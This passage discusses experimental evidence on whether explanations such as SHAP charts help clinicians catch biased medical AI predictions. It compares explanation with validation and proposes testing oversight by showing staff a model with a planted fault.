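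The experiments are most relevant to the premise that a doctor can use an explanation to decide whether to trust a particular prediction. Jabbour's results are evidence against this premise for images, since clinicians followed biased predictions even when the explanations exposed the bias. Cinà and colleagues can reply that the criticism applies mainly to images, because pixels lack the clear meaning of measurements such as glucose.

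There is less evidence for such measurements. The experiment with 63 doctors used SHAP values for named clinical factors, but it measured how readily they accepted advice, not how well they rejected incorrect advice. An experiment like Jabbour's, using SHAP charts of laboratory values and a model with a known fault, would test the strongest part of the defence.

The medical students' greater deference suggests that clinical experience offers some protection, but the biased model still misled Jabbour's participants, who were qualified clinicians treating a familiar problem. Neither experiment tested the remedy that Cinà and colleagues propose, which is training in how to read explanations.

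The experiments support Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam's view that much of the benefit comes from an accurate prediction. Adding an explanation changed the performance of the ophthalmologists, neurosurgeons and sonographers much less than adding the prediction had. But none of these experiments compared explanation with validation. Validation can also miss a bias that affects only patients over 80 if the test data contain few of them or nobody reports their results separately.

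Experiments with a handful of cases per doctor also don't test oversight over time, which Cinà and colleagues consider the most important role of explanations. Suppose an explanation gives each doctor only a 5% chance of noticing and reporting a fault when it affects a patient. That would protect very few patients, but after 60 affected patients the chance of at least one report would be about 95%, if the doctors acted independently. The reports would be useful only if doctors complained less often about sound models. A hospital could measure this by showing staff explanations from a model with a planted fault and from a sound one, and comparing how often they raise concerns about each.
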